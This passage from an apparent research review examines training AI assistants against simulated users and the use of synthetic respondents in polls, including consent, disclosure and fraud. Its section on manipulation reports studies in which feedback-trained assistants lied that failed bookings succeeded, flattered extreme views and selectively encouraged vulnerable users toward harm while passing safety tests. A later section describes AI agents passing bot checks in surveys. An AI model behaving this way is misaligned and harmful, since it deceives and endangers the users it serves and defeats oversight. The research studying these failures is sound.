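Simulated users harm training when they overrate some kinds of reply more than others. Overrating every reply by one point would do no harm, because GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score. A simulator that praises everything, a tendency Zhou and colleagues found in simulated feedback, also gives the assistant little to learn from.

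Errors build up over a conversation too. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, prove a limit on how far an assistant's total reward with simulated users can differ from its reward with real ones:

difference ≤ R × Σ (H − i) δᵢ, summed over i = 0 to H − 1

H is the number of turns and R is the largest possible reward per turn. The error δᵢ is the average distance between the simulator's and the real user's distributions of responses at turn i. Early errors count for more because they affect every later turn. If the error is δ at every turn, the sum is 15δ for five turns and 55δ for ten. This is a worst case, and the errors apply to only one version of the assistant. Training changes the assistant, which can then steer conversations into situations that the simulator handles worse.

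In one experiment, training against a prompted simulator made a small assistant worse at editing documents. Its score for overlap with the target text fell from 32.2 to 26.1, and its average output grew from about 2,500 tokens to 4,000. Training against a fine-tuned simulator instead raised the score to 34.6. On maths tutoring, both simulators raised accuracy, from 82.3% to 89.3% with the prompted one and 91.5% with the fine-tuned one. The experiment doesn't show that the fine-tuned simulator worked better because it was more like a human. The paper presents it as aligned with human behaviour, but its training conversations came from a larger model.

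The reward in that experiment depended only on the final document or answer, not on the simulated user's approval. Other training systems also check results directly. *LOGIGEN* (2026), for example, compares the final state of a database with the correct one. These checks make it harder for an assistant to earn a reward by flattering the simulated user, but the simulator can still influence what the assistant learns. Wang and colleagues found that prompted simulators sometimes gave away the correct answer, and an assistant trained on them could learn to wait for it.

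### Changing only the simulator

Suh and colleagues trained copies of one assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, against different user simulators, with the same judges and training method. The main simulators all used the same 14-billion-parameter model. One was prompted to play a user, and another was trained further on real users' messages from WildChat.

The team then had 283 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two of the assistants. At each of at least five turns, the participant saw both replies without knowing which assistant wrote them, chose one and continued from there. These are the results, with ties counted as half a win:

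| Comparison | Share won by the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-playing model, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against trained with role-playing model | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

People therefore detected no benefit from training the assistant against the role-playing model. In their comments, participants often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as more natural and engaged, though some found its answers too long when they wanted short ones.

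The role-playing model wrote its own opening messages, while the fine-tuned simulator took over after a real person's opening. Some of the fine-tuned simulator's advantage may therefore come from the real openings.

The team's automatic test suggests how much. WildBench contains 1,024 tasks from real conversations, each with a checklist of about 11 requirements, and three language models judged whether each reply met them:

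| Simulator used in training | Requirements met | Wins against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | |
| Role-playing model | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-playing model, real opening | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-playing model, real opening and varied personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned simulator, real opening | 61.5% | 68.4% |

Adding real openings to the role-playing model closed 3.0 points of the 7.9-point gap. Varied personas, such as an impatient user or one who makes many typing errors, closed only another 1.1 points. The human study didn't include either of these improved simulators, so it doesn't show whether people would notice the rest of the gap.

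WildBench may also favour the fine-tuned simulator, because its tasks and the simulator's training data both come from WildChat, although the team kept the test conversations separate. The assistant trained with this simulator had its largest advantages in creative writing, role play and editing. In maths and programming, its results didn't differ significantly from those of the assistant trained with the basic role-playing model.

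A larger model helped the fine-tuned simulator more than the role-playing one. Assistants trained against fine-tuned simulators with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of the requirements. With role-playing models of 14 and 32 billion parameters from the newer Qwen3 family, the figures were 57.5% and 59.2%. The paper describes the increase from 57.5% to 59.2% as not significant, but in direct comparisons the assistant trained with the larger role-playing model won 53.3% of the time, just outside the margin of error. The team didn't try any of the much larger commercial models as simulators.

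The assistant may not have needed a simulator. Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant on single replies to real WildChat conversations, using the same judges. It met 61.0% of the WildBench requirements and won 49.3% of comparisons with the assistant trained against the fine-tuned simulator. WildBench suits this method because it also tests single replies to existing conversations, so an assistant can't score higher by asking a useful question earlier. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator did better in simulated conversations, by about one to two points out of 100, but people did not compare the two assistants.

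### Testing with a different simulator

Human studies are expensive, so Suh and colleagues suggest a cheaper check, which is to test the assistant with simulators that it didn't meet in training. They scored the conversations out of 100:

| Simulator used in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-playing model | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
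| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned simulator, different WildChat data | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The two trained assistants look equally good when the role-playing model acts as the user, but their scores differ by almost ten points when either fine-tuned simulator does. A developer who tested only with the simulator used in training would miss the difference.

The check ranked the trained assistants in the same order as people did, but it greatly overstated the benefit of role-playing training. Even with the unfamiliar simulators, the assistant trained that way scored 12 points higher than the untrained one, whereas people had no preference between them. One likely reason is that the same judge models scored the assistant in both training and the check, so it could keep any habits that earned high scores from them. A better check would change the judge as well as the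 simulator.

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) used this kind of check on newer models in *MIMESIS*. They trained a simulator with 9 billion parameters on human conversations and on 13 awkward behaviours, such as changing the requirements or failing to answer a question properly. They trained one agent against this simulator and another against GPT-5.5 playing the user, then tested both with nine other simulators. The agent trained against their simulator did better with all nine, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1. This suggests that the problem with role-playing users isn't limited to small models. However, the team didn't test the trained agents on people, and the nine simulators could share the same faults.

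### Results that point the other way

Training against role-playing simulated users has sometimes produced an assistant that people prefer. *CollabLLM* (2025) used them to simulate how a conversation might continue after each reply, and rewarded replies that led to better conversations. In a study with 201 people writing documents, satisfaction was 17.6% higher than with assistants not trained to collaborate, and people finished 10.4% faster. Suh and colleagues used CollabLLM's role-playing prompt and followed its study design, but found no benefit. This may be because they scored whole conversations instead of estimating the long-term effect of each reply, but no experiment has tested that difference on its own.

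Naous, Boutilier and colleagues found a much smaller advantage for fine-tuned simulators than Suh and colleagues did. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant against 4-billion-parameter simulators, starting every conversation with a real person's message. With the same judge scoring the training conversations, the assistant met 39.8% of the WildBench requirements after training with a prompted simulator and 40.6% after training with a fine-tuned one. With the same assistant and real opening messages, Suh and colleagues reported 37.8% and 42.9%. Suh and colleagues used larger simulators, which may have made fine-tuning more valuable.

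Naous and colleagues also had the simulator rate each reply, so that training didn't need a separate judge. This cut the computation by more than half, and the best assistant met 41.4% of the requirements. But in 909 other conversations, such ratings correlated with real users' ratings at only about 0.38 to 0.40. The simulators had learned to rate from Gemini 3.1 Pro's guesses about what users thought, so an assistant trained on their ratings is partly learning to give replies that Gemini would predict users like.

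The evidence for fine-tuned simulators is promising but narrow. Suh and colleagues trained assistants with only 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading assistants of late 2026, and tested only the larger size with people. All the conversations were in English, and the simulators' training data came only from WildChat. They also describe training only one assistant per simulator from each starting model, so their confidence intervals reflect variation between participants or tasks but not between training runs. To keep simulated conversations close to what the simulator was trained on, they suggest starting from real conversations and simulating only a few turns, or collecting new human conversations as the assistant changes. However, very short simulations would remove much of the reason for training on whole conversations.

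### Assistants that learned to manipulate

An assistant rewarded for users' approval can also earn it by manipulating them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to behave safely. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also played the users and rated the replies, except in one setting where GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings. Training treated especially good and bad ratings as thumbs up and thumbs down. The conversations lasted only one or two turns.

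In one setting, the assistant had to make a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. The simulated user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating when the assistant admitted it, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In other settings, it learned to agree with extreme political views and to leave out the dangers of harmful actions that users were considering.

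The most troubling result came from therapy-like conversations in which users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Williams and colleagues made a small share of the simulated users "gameable", meaning they would reward the assistant for encouraging them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote background details suggesting that these users were gullible or depended on the chatbot, and that the rest were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage them while giving the others appropriate advice.

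A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that 98% of users approve only of sensible advice and 2% approve only of encouragement:

| What the assistant does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sensible advice | 98% |
| Encourages everyone | 2% |
| Encourages only the gameable users | 100% |

The harmful advice adds only a little reward, but it carries no penalty in the ratings. A safety check on randomly chosen conversations would also find it in only one of every 50.

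The team tried to prevent this by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they had little effect on the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. But they improved the assistant's scores on standard tests of flattery and toxic language, so the assistant looked safer than it was.

Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but not reliably. In the booking setting, it stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the assistant still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

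### From simulated audiences to real ones

In a later study, *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether what pleases simulated people also pleases real ones. They trained two models, each with about 8 billion parameters, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people who chose between pairs of messages, and training reinforced the winning messages.

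The trained models won more often with the simulated audience, and most of the measured kinds of harmful content became more common. The best-known figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, comes from one model under one training method, where the share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. With the same method, the other model's share fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

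El and Zou then showed people pairs of product descriptions, one from a trained model and one from the original. People chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), which is evidence that persuasive writing learned from simulated customers can carry over to real people. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose only from 2.28% to 2.60% after training, so extra false claims can explain very little of the trained model's advantage. The experiment is therefore not evidence that deception carries over too.

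### What simulated users can show about real susceptibility

Williams and colleagues chose which simulated users would reward harmful advice, so the 2% is not an estimate of how many people are vulnerable. The study shows that if a few users reward manipulation and the assistant can recognise them, training can teach it to manipulate them. That is useful to know even without a count of such people, provided that some exist.

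Developers can also use simulated users to test whether an assistant treats vulnerable people differently. They can give it two users who have the same problem and differ in only one trait, as Williams and colleagues did for some of their examples. In *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (2025), models that had information about their targets' weaknesses used manipulative emotional appeals more heavily on emotionally sensitive targets than on resilient ones (1.80 against 1.12 on a scale from 0 to 2). Such tests measure which tactics a model tries but not whether those tactics would work on a person.

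*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes a study of 10,101 people in which the frequency of a model's attempts to manipulate them didn't reliably predict how successful the attempts were. It also describes an experiment in which GPT-4o advisers with a hidden objective raised the odds that people chose the worse option five- to eightfold. People still rated these advisers as helpful, so an assistant could harm real users and still earn their approval.

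Simulators could be more or less susceptible to manipulation than real people. An instruction-tuned model that agrees too readily may give in to pressure that a real customer would resist, while a simulator that is too rational and well informed, as the Columbia twins were, may resist a trick that works on people. To find out, researchers would have to show people and simulators the same messages and compare how far each shifts. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) describes the human half of such a comparison, in which 120 participants received manipulative and neutral replies and researchers measured the effects on their judgement, trust and compliance.

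Some weaknesses are easier to simulate because they depend on what people can see rather than on their personality. No customer can tell from the chat alone that a booking has failed, so a lie that it succeeded would probably please many real people at first. Emotional dependence on a chatbot may take months to develop, so one or two simulated messages can't show how it would happen. An assistant that never manipulates simulated users may have been exposed only to the weaknesses that the simulation's designers thought to include.

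## Consent, disclosure and misuse

Better simulation would fix most of the faults covered so far, but it wouldn't settle whether anyone should answer for other people without asking them. It would also make digital twins more intrusive and misleading adverts easier to perfect.

### Losing a say

In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (2024), Agnew, Bergman and colleagues reviewed 16 proposals to replace human participants with language models or similar systems. Thirteen were papers and three were commercial products. Ten favoured the idea with few reservations, five were mixed and one was mainly critical. Speed was a motive in 14, cost and more diverse data in eight each, and protecting participants from harm in six. The 16 included Argyle and colleagues' election study, for which more diverse data was the only one of these four motives.

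Some of Agnew and colleagues' objections concern the models of the time, which made up facts, represented minority views badly and reflected attitudes from when their training ended. They accept that better technology may solve these problems. They mainly argue that replacing participants with models would still conflict with the values of representation, inclusion and understanding.

For Agnew and colleagues, representation means finding out what people need and responding when it changes. A model learns from text that people once wrote, and those people cannot correct it when it misstates their views. Inclusion means sharing power. Participants can withhold data, leave, complain, or report an unethical study to a regulator or a journalist, and because a model does none of this, researchers who use one gain the power that participants had. Agnew and colleagues find it ironic that some researchers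 propose simulating minorities as a remedy for their exclusion.

The argument about understanding is more philosophical. When someone rates a web page 2 out of 7, a researcher infers that the person disliked it, partly from knowing what it is like to give such a rating. Agnew and colleagues imagine an alien in the laboratory nudging the mouse, so that the computer records a 2. No sensible researcher would include this in the results, because there is no reason to think the alien disliked the page. Language models are less foreign than the alien because they learn from human text, but Agnew and colleagues doubt that a researcher can imagine being in a model's place the way they can imagine being in a person's.

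This matters little to someone who only wants a forecast. If simulated ratings reliably predicted real ones, a company could use them without believing the model liked anything. The argument about power is harder to answer, though it is weak where participants had little power to lose, as in a survey about shampoo. Opinion polls are less clear-cut. FiftyPlusOne, a website that averages US polls, argues in *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) that polls are a way of talking to voters. On this view, even a perfect forecast of the answers would not be a poll.

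Defenders of simulation can reply that it often doesn't replace anyone. Argyle and colleagues wrote that researchers could use language models "prior to or in the absence of human data", which are two very different uses. If a team tests its questions on a model before a survey, people still answer the survey, and the questions are probably clearer. A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) makes a similar distinction in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026). It sees particularly serious risks when anyone uses simulated answers for more than clearly labelled pretests, pilots or exploration.

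Simulation is harder to judge when there is no human data. Some people have no fixed address or never answer surveys, and a small charity may be unable to afford a survey. A simulation might do better than its staff's guesses. But people whom surveys miss have often left less text for a model to learn from, and nobody can check the simulation without reaching some of them. The charity could reasonably use it to decide whom to visit and what to ask, but not to announce what these people think. Agnew and colleagues would go further and let these people decide whether they want a simulated substitute, set its agenda and supervise it.

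Of the motives for simulating users, protecting participants is the one to which the paper's technical objections apply least. One proposal gives the example of testing what to say to a suicidal person. Simulation avoids experimenting on people in crisis, but if it is wrong, the first real people to hear the advice bear the risk instead.

### Consent to a twin

A digital twin represents one real person, who has an interest in who builds it and what they ask it, while a simulation built from a few demographic facts usually doesn't expose any particular person.

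Agreeing to take a survey doesn't clearly cover the use of one's answers to simulate respondents. The Insights Association, a US trade body for market research, warns in *Code in Action* that participants may not expect this use. It advises researchers to explain it in plain terms, and to think carefully before including data if the original consent doesn't cover it. In its earlier advice, *IA's Code In Action*, the association doubted that most participants knew enough about synthetic participants to give informed consent. It recommended telling them, at a minimum, that later studies might use their data. That notice is too little for building a digital twin of a participant, because someone who agrees to "future research" probably imagines an analyst rereading their old answers, not a model producing new ones.

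A twin can answer questions that the participant never answered. Under AAPOR's *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), participants may refuse any question, but if someone skips one about abortion or debt, a researcher can still put it to their twin. A more accurate twin makes this problem worse because its guess is more likely to be right. Withdrawing is also harder once a model has been trained on a participant's answers, because removing one person's influence from it is a difficult technical problem. If the twin instead depends on having an interview transcript in its prompt, deleting the transcript disables it.

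Removing names gives limited protection. A combination of 500 answers is almost certainly unique, and Mehri and colleagues trained a model to write descriptions that make it easier to tell which conversations came from the same user. Before researchers release data about participants, the AAPOR code now requires them to consider what readily available AI tools could reveal.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their preferences, health or behaviour. A twin of an identifiable customer fits this definition, even if the company built it from public posts. The GDPR doesn't ban profiling, but it sets conditions:

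- The company needs a legal basis. This can be consent, or a "legitimate interest" that the person's own interests don't override.
- It has to tell people what it uses their data for. They can object, and if the purpose is direct marketing, the company must stop.
- Stricter rules apply to information about health, religion, political opinions and some other subjects, which a two-hour life interview will usually contain.
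- People have a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, with some exceptions. Refusing someone a loan because of their twin's answers could fall under this rule, while using a thousand twins to choose a slogan normally wouldn't.

The GDPR is more lenient towards scientific research, which may reuse data collected for another purpose if there are safeguards. Market researchers therefore have a lot to gain from a broad definition of scientific research. Two of their trade bodies, EFAMRO and Esomar (2026), welcomed the European Data Protection Board's effort to clarify how the GDPR applies to such research. The GDPR exempts purely personal activity, so it may not cover someone who builds a twin of a former partner from old messages and never shares it.

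### Simulated answers published as a poll

Simulated respondents are now an ordinary commercial product. The polling company YouGov (2026) sells Parallax, a service in which AI twins answer a client's questions immediately and members of its panel "validate in 30 minutes". According to FiftyPlusOne, the survey-software company Qualtrics announced in March 2026 that clients could combine human and synthetic panels on one platform. Simile, the company that grew out of the interview-agent research, raised $100 million in February 2026.

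Buyers have little independent evidence about these products. The research consultancy Naxion notes in *The Evolutionary Advance of Synthetic Respondents* that sellers rarely offer their panels for outside testing. Most critics have therefore tested respondents they made themselves with a general-purpose model, and a seller can reply that its own product is better. YouGov's clients can at least compare the twins with its live panel, provided that the validation covers the same questions and YouGov reports where the twins were wrong.

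The clearest documented case of simulated answers presented as public opinion dates from March 2026. Heartland Forward, an American policy organisation, released a *Maternal Health Poll* (2026) reporting that 88% of Americans see deaths related to pregnancy and childbirth as a serious problem. Aaru, a company that sells simulations, had produced the answers without interviewing anyone. A paragraph at the end of the summary explains that Aaru simulates thousands of individuals "built from real demographic and behavioral data", and calls the results exceptionally accurate and free of bias without giving any supporting figures.

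The 88% figure may well be close to the truth, but other results are much harder to defend. According to the summary, nearly 60% of respondents, and 67.7% of those in rural areas, reported that they or someone close to them had complications in pregnancy or childbirth. A language model generated these answers and nobody reported such experiences, but readers could mistake the figures for evidence about women's health. The summary also gives a 22-point gap between Black and White respondents in extreme concern, and Pew found that simulated samples tend to exaggerate differences between groups.

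The news site Axios covered the findings in *Olivia Walton* (2026). Tangermann reports in *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?* that the story first presented them as research on the views of American adults. Axios later added that Aaru is "an AI simulation research firm". But in the corrected story, Axios still says the findings show whom a majority of people trust, so a reader who doesn't know what such a firm does would still take them for survey results.

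FiftyPlusOne describes a second AI-generated "poll" from the same month, by the Public Sentiment Institute, and excludes all such results from its averages, along with samples that mix real and simulated people. The statistical reason is that each real poll adds new information from a known number of people, while 50,000 simulated respondents may contain no more information than 500. Simulations also tend to share errors, and if they are based on polls that contain simulated answers, they could obscure the public's actual views. Bang and colleagues' measure could partly address these concerns by letting an aggregator count a good simulator as about 23 extra people. That would make almost no difference to an average of several polls of 1,000 people each, so FiftyPlusOne loses very little by leaving simulations out.

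### What the professional rules require

AAPOR members amended their code in June 2026, three months after the Heartland Forward release. The code now defines survey participants as human beings and states that nobody should use words like "poll" and "survey" for AI-generated data. Anyone who publishes simulated answers must label them as simulated, explain how they were generated and give the number of human responses. Researchers must also disclose what they used AI for, how people checked its output, and the AI tools' limitations.

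According to the code, the word "poll" implies that people are the primary source of the data. A survey of 600 people and 400 simulated respondents might therefore still be called a poll, as long as the report makes clear that not all the respondents were human.

Esomar, an association of market researchers, and the International Chamber of Commerce set similar duties in their international code. *Why The ICC/Esomar Code Will Matter More Than Ever In 2026*, an article in Esomar's magazine Research World, explains that researchers must tell the public if they used synthetic data or AI, and disclose gaps in the research and the extent of human oversight. The code is mandatory for Esomar's members, and Daily Research News Online reports that more than 60 associations in over 50 countries endorse it. Research Live reported that the industry's technical standard, ISO 20252, also gained additions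 on AI and data quality in 2026.

AAPOR expects all survey researchers to follow these rules, but it can't force a company that never joined to stop calling a simulation a poll. Journalists and poll aggregators probably have more influence, because they can refuse to publish results that don't come with a description of the method.

Such refusals catch some dishonest firms, as two cases from the 2026 midterm campaign show. Both firms invented their numbers, and neither is known to have simulated anyone. Median Strategies published a poll that put Francesca Hong 23 points ahead in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, which David Crowley won by half a point. Neal Rothschild's *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026) reports that the mayor of Los Angeles cited another Median poll as a sign of momentum and deleted the post once the fraud came out. FiftyPlusOne had kept Median's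 polls out of its database because the firm didn't answer questions about its methods, according to PBS's *What to know about the fake election poll numbers shared and retracted*.

*Fake Polls, Misleading AI Answers* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) describes how The New York Times, FiftyPlusOne and other aggregators included results from Wedgewood Polls before the firm admitted on 20 October that most of those results had no real data behind them. The firm did so after FiftyPlusOne had examined its raw data and asked it for comment. By then, AI platforms had used its polls in answers about 15 election races.

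Simulation could make this kind of fraud worse. Someone could have a language model generate thousands of plausible individual responses, with realistic ages and contradictions, and hand them over as raw data. Neither case shows that anyone has done this. Mary Radcliffe, FiftyPlusOne's head of research, told PBS that Median might not have been caught if its answers had been plausible, because the industry depends on trust.

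### Testing persuasion on simulated people

Campaigns and advertisers have long tested messages on small groups of people, and most of this is harmless. Companies already sell simulations for political use, and Semafor reported on Aaru's election-related work in 2024. For *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) interviewed Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, whose team studied when parties can use simulated focus groups.

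Unlike a real focus group, a simulated one has no witnesses who could expose misuse. If a campaign tries out a false rumour on 12 real voters, any of them may tell a journalist. Agnew and colleagues make the same point about unethical research, which a simulated participant won't report.

The other is that testing one more message costs almost nothing, which can make up for a simulator's weak accuracy. Suppose that the real effects of a set of messages follow a bell curve, and that simulated effects correlate with them at ρ. A campaign picks the message with the best simulated result. On average, the real effect of its choice exceeds that of a typical message by

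ρ × m(n) standard deviations

where m(n) is how far the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average. For 10 messages it is 1.54, and for 1,000 it is 3.24. With a correlation of only 0.5, choosing among 1,000 messages gains 1.62 standard deviations. That is slightly more than a campaign would gain from a perfect test of 10 messages on real people. The calculation assumes that the 1,000 messages really differ, whereas a model asked for 1,000 slogans may write the same few over and over. It still suggests that poor accuracy is less of a safeguard against manipulation than it seems.

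In El and Zou's experiment, real people somewhat preferred sales pitches tuned on a simulated audience, which is evidence that such tuning can work. Scammers could use simulated victims to refine a scam in the same way, but this remains a fear. The AI frauds that Neal Rothschild describes worked by impersonation. In one, criminals used AI-generated likenesses to pose as executives of the consultancy Arup on a video call, and an employee followed their instructions to transfer more than $25 million. The criminals needed convincing copies of people the victim trusted, not predictions of how the victim would respond.

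### AI-written answers in human surveys

Language models can also be used to fake responses to surveys meant for real people. The political scientist Sean Westwood showed in 2025 that an AI agent can complete online surveys as though it were a person and pass nearly all the usual checks for bots. His result does not show how common this fraud is.

A 2025 study by Frederic Traylor, described in The Quantum Record's *Fraudulent Data Influencing Decision-Making*, found evidence of AI-written answers in real surveys. Traylor compared written answers about hydrogen energy from a managed online panel and from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Human coders judged that 7.5% of the Mechanical Turk answers and 0.8% of the panel's were probably AI-generated. Coders can miss AI-written answers or mistake human ones for AI. Some of the flagged answers may also have come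 from real participants who pasted in a chatbot's text, so the study does not show that autonomous agents took the surveys.

Panel operators can verify identities, contact participants again, block repeat entries, and screen for answers that come too fast or look generated. AAPOR's code requires researchers to report which checks they made, or say they made none. Choosing the participants, as Pew does for its panel, is probably a stronger defence than inspecting their answers. Courtney Kennedy, who oversees Pew's methods, sees AI-written answers as a growing threat but still considers rigorous polls reliable, according to *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026).

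AI-written answers also make simulators look better than they are, because researchers check simulators against human surveys. Suppose that a share q of a panel's answers come from AI agents that answer just as the simulator does. If P is the distribution of real people's answers and Q is the simulator's, the panel reports

P′ = (1 − q)P + qQ

and the measured distance becomes

TVD(P′,Q) = (1 − q) × TVD(P,Q)

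If AI writes 10% of the answers, a simulator that is 0.20 away from people appears to be 0.18 away. The correction in prediction-powered inference shrinks by the same proportion. In the earlier example, the simulator predicted 60% where 51% of people said yes, a correction of nine points. If a tenth of those 400 respondents were AI agents, the measured share of yes answers would be 51.9% and the correction would shrink to 8.1 points.

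Errors of this size hardly affect a national total, but they can distort results for small groups. Suppose that 1% of people belong to some group, and a survey of 1,000 participants pays extra to members. If 20 of the participants are AI agents all claiming to be members, they outnumber the roughly ten real members two to one. A simulator that matched this group's answers would mostly be matching the output of other models. In-person interviews and records of behavior, such as votes or sales, are safer than an open online panel for checks on small groups.

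### What a report should disclose

A report that uses simulated people should tell readers enough to judge the figures without trusting whoever sells the simulation. AAPOR's code covers much of this, and the evidence on how simulations fail suggests some additions:

- **The nature of the figures, wherever they appear.** "A simulation predicts that 88% of Americans would call this a serious problem" is honest, while "88% of Americans call this a serious problem" is not. A note on the last page comes too late, because headlines and social media posts leave it out.
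- **The number of people interviewed, separately from the number simulated.** If nobody was interviewed, the report should state that the number is zero.
- **How the answers were made.** This includes the model and its version, the date, the persona prompts, the exact questions, the settings and the number of runs. Verian, a survey firm, points out in *What is "Synthetic Sample"* that companies rarely document how much such choices affect the results.
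- **Whose data went into the simulation,** and whether those people agreed to this use.
- **Results of tests against real people,** with the raw errors for similar questions and for every group in the report, the score of a simple guess, and the name of whoever ran the test. If the seller keeps its prompts secret, it can still let outsiders test the product on questions whose answers it hasn't seen.
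- **An honest margin of error.** The usual formula gives 5,000 simulated respondents a margin of about 1.4 points, but this covers only the randomness of the model's draws. The real uncertainty has to come from the tests against people.
- **No invented experiences.** A simulation can predict how many people would report a difficult birth, but a report shouldn't count simulated patients as if they had reported one.
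- **Who paid for the work,** and whether they or the company that ran the simulation gain from the result.
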